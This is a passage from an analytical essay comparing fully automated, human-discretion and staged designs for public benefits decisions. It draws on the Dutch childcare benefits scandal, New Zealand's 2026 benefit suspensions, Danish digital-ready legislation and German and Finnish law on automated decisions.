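The program cannot match jobs to a person's mental capacity or social skills, so the assessor reviews its list and may remove unsuitable jobs, which can raise the person's degree of disability. Among applicants who ended up just above the 35% threshold, assessors had raised the degree of disability for 46% of those in the lowest-paid third and 33% of those in the highest-paid third. Without these changes, a quarter of the low-paid group would have fallen below the threshold, compared with less than 5% of the high-paid group.

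About a quarter of assessors were more lenient than average with one of these wage groups and stricter than average with the other. So even a very tightly scripted process had the kind of noise Sunstein describes, in which judges differ over which claimants they favour. A supporter of full automation could reply that the agency should remove the assessor too, but then a quarter of the low-paid applicants just above the threshold would lose their benefit. The data do not show whether that would be an improvement. Some assessors may have bent the rules out of sympathy, or they may have known that a man who panics around strangers could not do the reception job on his list.

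### Noise and missing information

A standard formula helps separate these possibilities. When someone estimates a quantity repeatedly, the average squared error equals the square of the bias (how far the average answer is from the truth) plus the square of the noise (the standard deviation of the answers).

Suppose an older woman needs 10 hours of home care a week. Officials' answers average 10, with a standard deviation of 3, so their average squared error is 9. Software gives her 12 hours every time, a squared error of 2², or 4. By this measure the software is more accurate, even though it is always wrong and the officials are right on average. The variation in officials' answers, or noise, therefore causes error as well as unfairness, as *Governing by Algorithm?* (Sunstein, 2022) stresses.

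Now suppose that the needs of people who look identical in the data vary with a standard deviation of 4 hours, and that only an official who visits them can detect the differences. The software's average squared error rises by 4², to 20, while the officials' stays at 9. The software is more accurate only if this standard deviation is below about 2.2 hours.

The argument over consistency probably depends mainly on whether the file contains everything relevant to the decision. A child's age is all an official needs to choose an age band for child benefit, so any variation between officials is error. When an applicant has a bad back or is frightened, much of what matters may be missing from the file, and some of the variation between officials may be a response to it. The Australian government defends its aged-care tool partly because it treats people uniformly, which in effect assumes that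 the differences missing from the file are small.

### Correcting software and correcting people

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, list many ways officials go wrong besides noise. People tire and forget, look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, give too much weight to recent and memorable events, and show racial and gender bias. Working in groups can make things worse, because members may suppress their doubts or leave the work to others. Coglianese and Lai illustrate this with the Challenger disaster and the Bay of Pigs invasion, but they don't claim that AI would have prevented either.

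Bail, which they also discuss, is closer to an ordinary government decision. They cite research projecting that a program could cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% with no increase in crime. In the Blog of the APA's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), Sunstein adds that the strictest judges could reduce crime as much as they do now while jailing only 48.2% as many people. He thinks these judges do badly with the highest-risk defendants because they give too much weight to the current charge.

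These are projections from past records, and bail is an unusually favourable case for software because a court can later learn whether a defendant it released committed a crime. A benefits agency rarely learns as clearly whether a claimant could have worked. A program trained on officials' past decisions rather than on outcomes may remove their random inconsistencies but, as Coglianese and Lai acknowledge, keep their shared biases.

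They also argue that a single algorithm may be easier to correct than many officials. From about 2010, the Social Security Administration tried to make its disability judges more consistent. It retrained them, reviewed the decisions of those with unusual records, and gave them all a program called "How MI Doing?", which let them compare their decisions with other judges'. According to GAO, the variation between judges fell by 5 percentage points from 2007 to 2015, which officials credited to quality checks and training. So people can become more consistent without automation, but the change was slow and most of the variation remained.

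The judges also became stricter. Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2023), in *Social Security Disability Reform and Implications for Employment*, found that the share of appeals granted fell by 22 percentage points from its 2008 peak of 69%, and attributed 28–36% of the fall, or about 6 to 8 points, to these measures. Some of the extra refusals may have been correct, but greater consistency does not prove that they were.

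Asylum decisions in 2026 are a more extreme example. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that 279 immigration judges were fired or resigned over two fiscal years, equal to about 38% of the earlier bench. Many of those who stayed also became stricter. In June, judges granted asylum in 5.5% of cases, so judges who granted at least half of their cases can have decided at most 11% of the total. Outcomes presumably now depend less on which judge hears the case, since almost every applicant loses. But we can't tell from this whether the applicants deserved protection.

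With software, a government could have made a similar change by altering a threshold. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, sees this control as an advantage because software does not shirk or pursue its own interests, though he also warns that an automated state may lack empathy. His argument depends on designers following the statute, because full automation leaves no caseworker who might refuse to apply rules that depart from it.

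### Staff time

The evidence on savings is weak. Coglianese cites an estimate that Estonia saves 2% of its GDP each year by automating bureaucratic processes. The estimate covers digital government in general, including online tax filing, and does not show how many staff hours are saved when software makes decisions.

In the Danish evaluation, 47% of the interest groups and researchers surveyed thought that reforms to make laws easier to automate had helped, at least to some extent, to create a more efficient public sector that handled data securely. The question combined efficiency with data security, and the evaluation relied on opinions rather than a count of hours saved. As a rough projection, if an official had needed five minutes for each of the 2.2 million recipients of the 1,000-kroner payment, the task would have taken about 183,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 110 people.

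Even if automation saves staff time, people who need help may not get more help. The agency can move staff to difficult cases or employ fewer people, as the Dutch grants office eventually did with its form processors. Anyone who counts extra help as a benefit of automation should therefore check the agency's staffing plan as well as its software.

### Laws written for software

Denmark has tried to remove one of the main obstacles to automation by changing how it writes laws. Its public bodies used to collect debts under different time limits, fees and appeal rules, and their data on each debt were incomplete and inconsistent, according to slides in the European Commission's *Digital-ready legislation* (2020). The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Political agreement regarding digital-ready legislation* attributes delays and overspending in public IT projects to badly worded laws.

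In January 2018 all the parties in parliament agreed that, from July that year, new bills should follow seven principles. Laws should be simple, support digital communication, allow automated processing, use the same concepts and data across agencies, keep data secure, reuse public IT systems, and help to prevent fraud and error. To allow automated processing, laws should use objective criteria where these are relevant and no professional judgement is needed, according to guidelines quoted in *Political and Systemic Push for the Pre-Acceptance of Digital and AI Solutions* (2023).

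The share of reviewed bills that met the automation principle rose from 9% in 2018–19 to 31% in 2019–20. The reviewers considered the principle relevant to only about half of bills, so compliance among those rose from about a fifth to about three fifths. Older laws changed much less. Of the senior officials interviewed, 63% answered "not at all" when asked whether they had systematically checked their ministry's existing legislation.

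Making a law easier to automate can also change who bears the risk of an error. Danish cities restrict older diesel vehicles, and cameras now read number plates and check them against the vehicle register. The law that allowed this made the owner responsible for a violation unless the driver accepts responsibility. Another law, covering millions of public debts with unreliable records, let the tax ministry use standard assumptions where there was reasonable doubt about the data and gave the authorities longer to collect. Checking every debt by hand would have been expensive, but under this law some people may have to disprove a debt that the state cannot properly document.

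*Political and Systemic Push* objects that the agreement had no public debate or review mechanism, and that nobody tracks which other forms of regulation ministries might have chosen. Gøtze (2024) accepts that such laws promote efficiency and equal treatment, but considers it difficult to balance objective criteria against open-ended discretion.

### Cases nobody foresaw

The most obvious objection to full automation is that no legislature or programmer can foresee every case. One reply is to write more exceptions. A clause could cover the widower whose hospital stay made him late, and software could check the hospital's records. This works for common circumstances that leave a reliable record, but it works badly for someone whose violent partner hid the letter, because no register contains that fact. Exceptions also combine, so ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, most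 of which the drafters will not have thought about.

Writing more exceptions also conflicts with the Danish approach. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Digitisation-ready legislation* lists multiple exceptions and vague terms among the features of a law that can prevent efficient digital administration.

The opposite response is to simplify the law so that it needs fewer exceptions. If everyone had a year to claim, the widower would not have to explain himself. Some people would receive money who would not have qualified under a stricter rule, but that may be worth accepting. Sunstein suggests that an algorithm might be acceptable if it paid a million deserving people and three undeserving ones. Denmark's payment was easy to automate because 1,000 kroner is a small sum and it is easy to verify whether someone received a benefit in April.

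But simplification is much less attractive when the payment is large or people's needs differ widely. A flat disability payment would be too little for someone who needs constant care and too much for someone who needs only a better chair. Some laws also concern matters that can't be reduced to a few facts. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *What is digital-ready legislation?* gives the best interests of the child as an example of a consideration that can justify special treatment under its principles. Even one of the most ambitious programmes for automating the law therefore leaves some decisions to professional judgement.

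### One error, many claimants

The second objection concerns scale. Calo and Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that legal challenges over matters from travel to disability have exposed a damaging pattern in automated decisions. Suppose 200 officials each have a 5% chance of misreading a new rule. About ten will get it wrong, and only their claimants will be affected. If one programmer has the same 5% chance of misreading it, either every claimant is affected or none is. The expected number of wrong decisions is the same, but the programmer's mistake may be harder to notice. A claimant refused by one official can learn that another official paid a neighbour in the same position, but if software refuses them both, they may well assume that this is the law.

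The usual reply is that agencies can monitor results and correct the code. Software has an advantage because an agency can find every claim it decided under a faulty rule and recalculate them all, whereas after a mistake by officials it may have to reopen the files one by one.

Monitoring works best on common errors. If an agency automates 5,000 decisions a week and an expert checks 100 of them at random, a bug that affects one decision in 50 has an 87% chance of appearing in the first week's sample. A bug that affects one in 5,000 will take 50 weeks on average to appear, and by then about 50 people will have received a wrong decision. Random samples are therefore least likely to catch errors involving rare combinations of circumstances, which the drafters are also most likely to have missed.

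Checking a sample also helps only if the checker knows the right answer. If the agency has misread the statute and its manual repeats the mistake, the checker will approve every decision based on it. A court may have to correct the agency, as happened with the Dutch rules on student travel, and a court can act only if somebody brings a case.

Correcting the code also doesn't undo all the harm. Public Health Post's *Medicaid Renewal and the Risks of Unenrollment* reports that more than half of the people who miss a renewal deadline remain without Medicaid for at least 12 months. If a bug had cut them off, the state could later restore their coverage and perhaps pay their old bills, but it could not go back and give them the treatment they had missed.

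## The case for officials who can depart from the rules

Legislators write general rules without knowing the circumstances of everyone they will apply to, so the rules fit some people badly. For example, agencies set deadlines to keep evidence fresh and workloads predictable, but neither aim requires them to turn away a man who missed a deadline because he was unconscious for the week before it. Supporters of discretion accept that most cases are not like this, but argue that someone must know enough about each case to recognise the exceptions and have the authority to change the result.

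Officials often learn the relevant facts only in conversation. Suppose a woman applying for unemployment benefit has to state on a form why her last job ended. She truthfully ticks "resigned", which costs her three months of benefit. An official who asked why she resigned would learn that her employer had stopped paying her, which many schemes accept as a good reason to leave. She doesn't mention it because she doesn't know that it matters, and the form has no question about it. A longer form could include a question about wages, but an official can also follow up an answer that the form's designers didn't expect. A language model can generate follow-up questions too, so this part of the argument is weaker than it was a few years ago.

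Knowing a person's circumstances is separate from having the authority to depart from the rules. Australia's aged-care assessors visit people at home and learn a lot about them, but they cannot override the tool. Elsewhere, a senior manager may have the power to waive a rule but never speak to a claimant.

### Lipsky and Zacka on frontline work

Lipsky gave the classic explanation of why officials keep some discretion whatever their superiors intend. In *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, Putri and Syahrina summarise his argument that frontline staff have limited resources and ambiguous guidelines, and have to interpret rules for people with complex needs. A rule may require jobseekers to take "reasonable steps" to find work, and someone has to decide whether three applications a week are reasonable for a man caring for his mother. An official with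 30 appointments and time for 20 also has to choose whom to see properly. Managers can forbid favouritism, but they can't remove that choice without giving officials more time.

Lipsky described what happens, which does not show that discretion is good. Calling discretion "unavoidable" is also too strong for simple programmes, since software now decides most Dutch child benefit claims on its own. Putri and Syahrina reviewed 21 studies of automation from 2020 to 2025 and found that its effect on discretion varied by sector. Job centres and similar services lost more discretion, while welfare offices generally kept more human involvement because their cases depended on context. Police kept the most, but this finding comes from a single study.

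The political theorist Bernardo Zacka studied what this work demands of people morally by working at the front desk of an antipoverty agency in the United States. In *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), he argues that officials have to be efficient, fair, responsive and respectful at the same time, although these aims conflict. For example, an official who spends ten extra minutes with a distressed man has less time for everybody waiting behind him.

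Under this pressure, Zacka thinks, officials tend to settle into a narrower version of the job. Some become indifferent and just process people. Some become enforcers who look for cheats. Others become devoted carers and exhaust themselves on a few clients at the expense of the rest. Each type responds to a real problem, whether queues, fraud or suffering, but neglects the other demands of the job. Zacka therefore places much of the responsibility on managers and colleagues, who can challenge an official's habits before they become fixed. On his account, an agency cannot just give its staff discretion and expect them to use it well.

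### Hardship clauses

A hardship clause lets a decision-maker depart from a rule when applying it would be seriously unfair in a particular case. Some clauses are open-ended, while others list the circumstances that count. Clauses also differ in who may use them. Dutch tax law, for example, gives its general hardship power to the finance minister, so the official who hears about the hardship may have to persuade someone else to act.

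US Social Security has a narrower power for late appeals. A claimant normally has 60 days after receiving a decision to ask for reconsideration, but the agency can accept a later request if there was "good cause". The examples in the regulations include an illness so serious that the claimant could not contact the agency in person, in writing or through someone else.

Suppose a man receives a refusal on 1 March, so his deadline to appeal is 30 April. He goes into hospital on 20 April, comes home on 4 May and appeals on 9 May, nine days late. Software that compares the dates will reject the appeal. An official using the good-cause rule has to ask whether he was too ill to write, whether a relative could have done it, and why he waited five days after coming home. He explains that his daughter lives abroad and that he could not manage the stairs to his letterbox until 8 May, and the official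 accepts the appeal.

The man has won only a second look at his claim, not any money. If the official was too generous, the agency has done one unnecessary review, whereas too strict a decision might have forced the man to apply again and lose months of back pay. This is a good reason to be lenient in doubtful cases, but not in every case, because people will stop meeting deadlines if they expect to be excused.

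Officials can also be allowed to adapt the procedure without having any power to change the amount paid. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions lets staff put a marker on a vulnerable person's disability claim. According to the Independent Case Examiner, who investigates complaints about the department, the marker alerts colleagues to take extra steps, such as processing the claim even if the person has not been in touch, or sending someone to help with the form.

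The same department can be very rigid about debt. The Independent Case Examiner explained in an earlier annual report that the procedures for Universal Credit, the department's main working-age benefit, require staff to recover every overpayment, whatever the cause. Someone who reported everything correctly may therefore have to repay money that the department sent by mistake. A department working entirely on paper could be just as rigid.

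### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Supporters of discretion often cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly demanded large sums from tens of thousands of parents. The Netherlands pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount later, and parents pay the rest. For years, the authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid their whole share for a given year were entitled to nothing for that year.

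Suppose a parent's childcare costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000 and her own share is €2,000, but she has proof of paying only €1,500 of that share. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she owed the full €10,000. If the authority had instead reduced her benefit in proportion to the costs she could prove, she would have owed about €420.

Parents challenged the rule in court and mostly lost. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, held that the law did not allow the authority to demand less. In October 2019 it reversed its position and ruled that parents who had paid part of the costs could keep a proportionate benefit, and that the authority had to weigh the consequences before recovering money. Parliament had not rewritten the relevant provisions, so the rigidity had come from how officials and judges read them as well as from the text.

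The search for fraud determined which parents faced the rule. In 2013, news that gangs had used Bulgarians to claim Dutch benefits led politicians to demand tougher controls. One fraud team at the tax authority investigated whole childminding agencies along with their customers. In its best-known case, it stopped the benefits of 232 families before establishing whether each family had done anything wrong. The authority also used a statistical program that scored applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for checking. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority later found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

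The all-or-nothing rule explains most of the size of the debts, while the risk program helps to explain who received them. Without the program, the fraud team would still have pursued parents through their childminders, and a parent with a €500 gap in her receipts would still have owed €10,000. Without the rule, the program would still have singled out foreigners unfairly, but many of the demands would have been for only hundreds of euros. Software probably also allowed the authority to collect from more people than it could have by hand.

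Responsibility was similarly spread out. Parliament had passed a strict law and then pressed for more enforcement. It added a hardship clause to the benefits law in 2020. That December, a parliamentary committee concluded that legislators, the government and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the tax authority, was among the officials who warned early on that it was treating parents unjustly, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*, but she lacked the authority to act on it. Her case supports the argument for discretion. The fraud team's conduct counts against it, because officials there had considerable freedom in how they investigated people and used it harshly. In Zacka's terms, much of the organisation had become an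 enforcer. The scandal is therefore poor evidence that an agency can prevent injustice merely by having a person handle the file.

Palmen is now the minister responsible for redress. NPO Radio 1 reported in October 2026 that about 70,000 people had come forward as possible victims and that the government had recognised 44,000 of them as affected parents. The budget was approaching €12 billion, though not all of it had been spent. That is around €270,000 per recognised parent, but the money also covers help for their children, debt relief and the cost of running the scheme. The total may still grow. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) raised the ruling in parliament in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

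The government had nearly finished its full assessments of parents' cases before 2026, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Much of the remaining work concerns additional damages. Parents can list their losses on a government website, which may produce an offer within a month, or tell their story to the foundation SGH, which takes about three times as long. Four in five choose SGH, even though both routes use the same principles, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Many evidently value being heard enough to wait for it. But some may expect more money from SGH, and after what happened, parents have reason to distrust a finance ministry website.

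SGH offers these parents a more personal process than the rigid rules they suffered under, but it has too few people to keep up with their claims. It closes about 300 cases a month and would need to close at least 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The MP Moinat (2026), in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, put the wait before SGH takes up a claim at 180 days, citing the newspaper *Trouw*.

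### How discretion can go wrong

Hardship clauses tend to favour people who can explain themselves. Suppose 1,000 people miss a deadline for good reasons. Half are confident dealing with officials, and 80% of them mention their reason. Only 30% of the other half do. If officials excuse everyone who mentions a good reason, they will excuse 400 of the confident people and 150 of the rest. Under a strict deadline, all 1,000 would lose their benefit, so the clause helps 550 people but creates a large gap between the two groups. Anyone who mainly wants fewer people to lose their benefit should support the clause, though someone more concerned with equal treatment might hesitate. The agency can narrow the gap by asking everyone who misses a deadline why they missed it.

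Discretion can also conceal prejudice. An official may find some applicants' stories less convincing because of their accents without knowing it, and each refusal looks reasonable on its own. Such patterns show up only when someone compares many decisions, as researchers did when they found large differences between judges.

Letting officials depart from the rules allows them to be harsher as well as kinder. A partial remedy is to allow departures only in the claimant's favour. This works for deadlines and debts, where the agency bears the cost. It works less well for scarce things such as supported housing, where an exception for one household takes a place from another.

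People also make plenty of ordinary mistakes. McCulloch reported in *Almost a quarter of beneficiaries paid incorrectly* that New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) correctly assessed the entitlements of only 77.6% of its clients in 2023/24, against a target of at least 95%. The ministry blamed complicated cases and the number of computer systems its staff had to use. Better software or simpler benefits might have helped, but the figure is a reason not to assume that a staffed office gets its cases right.

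### New Zealand's benefit suspensions

Officials need time as well as knowledge and authority, and in 2026 MSD ran out of time. A law that parliament had rushed through in 2025 required some people on benefits to confirm their circumstances at least once every 52 weeks. MSD began the checks in March and expected to do about 330,000 a year. It suspended payments to anyone who did not respond in time or left out required information.

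MSD expected about a third of the people who responded to report a change in their circumstances, but about 80% did, according to its *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026). Staff therefore had 2.4 times as many changes to deal with per reply as planned. Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* reports that only about 46% of reviews came in digitally. A fault in email notifications then prompted more people to contact the ministry.

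As the backlog grew, some people who had returned their forms on time lost their payments because nobody had processed the forms. The backlog led to suspensions for 2,460 people on main benefits and 11,990 who received supplementary help, such as money for housing, with some people in both groups. The average repayment was NZ$390 for main benefits and NZ$140 for supplementary ones. In some cases MSD fixed the problem before the next payment was due. *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out* (Crimp, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Christopher Luxon apologised, having told parliament the week before that he was confident no such thing had happened.

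The Public Service Association, a trade union, blames the loss of more than 700 jobs, almost 10% of the ministry's workforce (*MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt*, 2026). The union has an obvious interest in this explanation, and the cuts can explain only part of the backlog. If the teams doing the checks had lost a tenth of their staff, reversing the cuts would have given them about 11% more capacity, far too little to handle 2.4 times the expected number of changes. The forecast was the larger mistake, but an office with some spare staff could have cleared the first weeks' backlog sooner and discovered that the forecast was wrong.

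MSD could also have avoided these suspensions without giving anyone more discretion. A simple rule that payments continue once a form has arrived would have protected people while they waited. Instead, payments stopped by default unless a person acted to keep them going, which is the opposite of approve-only automation.

The law caused a second problem. Policy-makers had intended most pensioners to keep their Winter Energy Payment, a seasonal supplement, even if they missed a check, but nobody had written this into the law. The payments began on 28 April, and two days later a member of staff asked why some clients had lost theirs. Waatea News reports that the ministry answered this query, and others over the next three months, by explaining that the system was working as intended under the law. Senior leaders learned of the full problem only on 13 August. By then it had affected thousands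 of pensioners, and the final count was 16,270. The Spinoff's *MSD told thousands food was ‘not an essential need’* reports that Tom Evison, aged 84, lost his winter payment and his disability allowance through separate errors.

This episode is better evidence for the value of frontline judgement than the backlog. The software correctly applied a badly drafted law, and a person noticed the result made no sense. A hardship clause would have let staff restore the payment for one pensioner on 30 April, and a cluster of similar exceptions might have alerted managers by May. Even without a clause, managers could have treated the query as a possible fault in the law, not just a question about one client.

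The union expects automation to make such failures larger. Its national secretary argues in *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (Public Service Association, 2026) that MSD no longer has enough staff to monitor its growing use of automated decisions. MSD expects the checks to take less staff time after the first year because its records will be more up to date.

### Controls on discretion

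Supporters of discretion usually answer these objections by proposing written reasons, guidance, appeals and enough staff. An official who has to write down the reasons for an exception must connect it to facts that someone else can check. A reviewer can check "in hospital from 20 April, no relative nearby" more easily than "seemed honest". The agency can also search the recorded reasons for patterns. If one office excuses far fewer people than another, a manager can find out why. But the agency has to record refusals to make an exception too, because the people harmed by prejudice are mostly among those refused.

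Agencies also need to know what happens to people after a decision. When someone asked how many people had been left with less than $300 a week, MSD (2026) replied that it did not hold that information. Without it, managers can't easily tell which rules are causing hardship.

Guidance makes officials more consistent by giving them examples and factors to consider. In October 2026 the Dutch government proposed a law to clarify the steps and time limits for municipal help to parents affected by the benefits scandal (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). But staff may come to treat a list of examples as complete, which turns a clause meant to allow exceptions into another rigid rule. English courts guard against this by requiring an authority with discretion to remain willing to listen to someone whose case its policy does not cover.

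Appeals can correct an official who is too harsh, provided the claimant brings one and the appeal body is free to disagree. The Dutch parents could appeal throughout, but this did little for most of them before 2019 because the judges read the law the same way as the tax authority.

All of these controls take time, so the staff required depends on how many cases need them. Suppose a proper conversation and a written reason take half an hour. If 80% of New Zealand's 330,000 annual checks needed both, they would take 132,000 hours, the work of about 80 full-time officials. If only 5% did, five officials would be enough. A small team could therefore give careful attention to every unusual case, as long as the agency could identify those cases.

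## How staged designs divide cases between software and staff

In a staged design, software handles some cases or steps and staff handle the others. The example of the invented benefits office showed that this can cost less than automating everything or checking everything, as long as officials check the right claims. Agencies can choose those claims in several ways, so a claim that goes to an official under one design may be processed without review under another.

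Take Nadia, who applies for housing benefit. Her husband moved out in March and gives her no money, so she is entitled to the benefit on her own low wages. But neither of them reported the move, so the population register still lists him at her address, and the tax records show that he earns too much for the household to qualify. Software that combines the two records will classify her as ineligible, and nothing in her file looks odd.

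### Sorting by complexity

The agency can sort claims as they arrive, sending routine ones to software and complex ones to staff. In *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government*, Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis (2021) argue that people need more control when a decision depends on a lot of information, some of which can't be specified in advance; when past data omit part of that information; when it is unclear which law applies; or when rights and values conflict. Software can't easily detect most of these features, so an agency has to sort by rough signs such as self-employment, income from abroad or a thick medical file.

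Sorting saves a lot of staff time, because officials never open the routine claims. It can also send a claim about a foreign pension straight to someone who understands foreign pensions. Officials can catch errors in the kinds of case the designers expected to be difficult, and only people with visibly complicated claims have to wait. But a file can look ordinary when the facts of the case are unusual. Nadia's file has two adults, two salaries and complete records, so it counts as routine and the software refuses her the same day.

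Some sorting programs learn from past cases, so changes in the law can make them unreliable. Mitrou and colleagues mention a public body that tried AI on housing benefit applications but gave up because the legislation changed too often for the program to estimate income in advance.

### Approve-only automation

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) lets software approve applications but leaves every refusal to a person. According to its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the tools neither refuse applications nor recommend refusing them.

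Nadia does much better under this design. The software cannot approve her claim, so the claim goes to an official, who may ask about her husband. Nobody has to foresee her situation or recognise her file as unusual. Anyone the software would wrongly have refused gets the same protection, whatever the reason for the mistake. The official can still decide wrongly, for instance by trusting the register and never calling her.

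Nobody checks the approvals, though, so wrongful ones go through. Cheats can also try to learn what a successful application looks like, which is one reason IRCC keeps its rules secret. Partial approvals can also contain refusals. If Nadia asks for €300 a month and the software grants €200 and closes the case, it has in effect refused her the other €100. An agency that allows only people to refuse claims must have a person decide on that remaining amount.

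The share of staff time saved is smaller than the share of cases automated. For example, software might approve 700 of 1,000 claims. If each of these would have taken an official 15 minutes, and each of the other 300 takes 90 minutes, automation removes 70% of the claims but only 28% of the work (175 of 625 hours). If the agency cuts its staff by 70%, the remaining officials will have time for about two fifths of the claims sent to them, and the queue will grow every month.

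People with unusual lives are overrepresented in that queue. Suppose 85% of applicants born in the country have records complete enough for instant approval, compared with 35% of recent migrants, and everyone else waits 40 days for an official. If every applicant is entitled and eventually gets the money, the agency's refusal statistics will show no difference between the groups, but the average wait will be 6 days for the first group and 26 for the migrants. Someone who can't pay the rent for 40 days may lose their home before the approval arrives, so a slow approval can harm them as much as a refusal.

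The official's experience changes too. If officials refuse 60 of the 300 claims, they refuse one in five, compared with about one in seventeen when they handled all 1,000. The applicants are no less honest than before, but an official who spends all day on doubtful claims may become more suspicious of everyone, much like Zacka's enforcers.

### Handing over missing or conflicting facts

With escalation, software starts on every case and hands it to a person when it cannot finish properly. Finland's Legal Register Centre, which collects fines, does this when people ask for more time to pay. Its *Decisions on the use of automation* lists conditions that an application must meet. For example, the applicant must have complied with any earlier payment decisions and must have sent only one such application that day. If an application fails any condition, an employee handles it.

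Officials review only the cases the software cannot settle, so they can catch errors that show up as missing or conflicting information, such as a missing payslip or two different dates of birth. They don't see records that are complete and consistent but wrong. Nadia's register entry and her husband's tax record do not contradict each other, so the software refuses her without involving an official. Even agreement between two registers can be weak evidence that the data is correct, since one may have copied it from the other.

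The agency could compare more sources. If it also received the address that Nadia's husband gave his new employer, the software would find the conflict and pass her claim to staff. But each comparison produces false alarms. If an agency makes 12 comparisons and each wrongly finds a conflict in 2% of claims, about 22% of correct claims will go to staff. Most of the people who wait will have moved house, changed their name, worked abroad or had several jobs.

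An official can take over just part of a case. Finnish law lets software decide a matter that requires individual judgement once an official has assessed the points that require it, according to Job Market Finland's *Instructions and support*. An official could establish, perhaps with one telephone call, whether Nadia and her husband still share a household, and software could then calculate her benefit.

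### Review on appeal

If staff review cases only on appeal, an agency saves nearly as much staff time as it would under full automation. Officials see few cases, and the claimants have already identified what they think is wrong. But claimants who do not object get no review, and wrongful approvals rarely come up because nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received.

Nadia's letter says that her household income is too high. If she realises that the agency counted her husband's salary, she can explain that he has left. She may instead assume that his salary counts while they are married, and so not appeal. If she appeals, she waits without the money unless the agency pays her in the meantime.

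Successful appeals are therefore a poor measure of how many mistakes an agency makes. Suppose 1,000 of an agency's 10,000 refusals are wrong. If 150 of the wrongly refused people appeal and 120 win, the agency will have overturned 1.2% of its refusals, though 10% were mistakes. The other 880 people will remain wrongly refused, and managers may take the low rate of overturned refusals as proof that the system works. If refusal letters became harder to understand, fewer people would appeal and the rate would fall further.

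The legal scholar Riikka Koulu and her colleague Terhi Esko read the statements that people and organisations submitted while the Finnish government was drafting general legislation on automation. India Education Diary's *Empowering Citizens* describes their conclusion that digital administration turns individuals into quality controllers. That is a lot to ask of someone like Nadia, who has no access to the system and is dealing with it just after her marriage has ended.

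### Random audits

An agency can also draw finished cases at random and have an official decide them again, preferably without knowing the software's answer. Auditing 2% of cases takes little staff time, and it delays nobody because the cases have already been decided. Unlike appeals, a random audit can find errors in people's favour, as well as errors against people who would never complain. If auditors find 20 mistakes in 400 cases, the agency can estimate its error rate at about 5%, and probably between 3% and 7%.

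Some of the cases that officials check have to be chosen at random. If officials check only the claims that a risk program flags, they will find errors mostly in the kinds of claims it already flags, and a program that learns from their findings will give that pattern more weight. Germany's Fiscal Code guards against this by requiring tax offices that use automated risk management to also choose a sufficient number of returns at random for officials to examine fully.

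Auditors tend to miss very rare errors, as the discussion of full automation showed, and they can also miss common ones if they only read files. Nadia's file would pass because all the documents agree, but an auditor who telephoned her would discover the mistake. But an audit of 2% of cases would probably not include hers. Her best hope is that auditors find a few other separated spouses and the agency then reviews every refusal based on a spouse's salary.

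Agencies can combine these designs. For example, approve-only automation leaves wrongful approvals unchecked, but auditing a random sample of approvals would show how common they are. An agency could also let staff excuse late appeals, so that a claimant who discovers a mistake after a few months can still have it corrected.

### Where the law requires a person

Several governments have set legal limits on which decisions software may make alone. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met. A margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether they are met, as when examiners grade a candidate.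 The permission can be quite specific, as in Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, which lets public broadcasters automate their fee notices where they have neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

The German rule excludes fewer decisions than it might seem to, because German courts usually decide for themselves what a vague statutory term means. An authority applying such a term therefore often has no margin of assessment in the legal sense, even if the term takes a lot of thought. Whether Nadia and her husband still form a household could be such a question. A separate provision may help her more. According to *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, a study of fully automated decisions, the legislature clarified that an authority's duty to investigate the facts also applies to automated procedures. The authority must consider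 relevant individual facts that a claimant reports, even if the automated process would not have collected them. But Nadia has to know that her husband's departure is relevant and have somewhere to report it.

Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, published by Finlex (2003), has included rules on automation since 2023. If parts of a matter require case-by-case consideration, software may decide the matter only after an official has assessed those parts. A person who receives an automated decision must be able to ask the authority to correct it, free of charge, and software may not decide that request. The authority does not have to offer this right when the decision approves a claim that concerns nobody else. This exception makes sense for Nadia's benefit but not for a building permit, because approving one person's plans may block a neighbour's light.

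Finnish agencies have set further limits and found some exceptions. Finnish Customs does not automate sanctions, but it has begun to use automation for some requests for administrative review. Austria is stricter. Its general law on administrative procedure requires a human to approve an authority's decisions, according to notes on a draft law published by the Austrian Parliament, although Austria already pays some family allowances without requiring an application.

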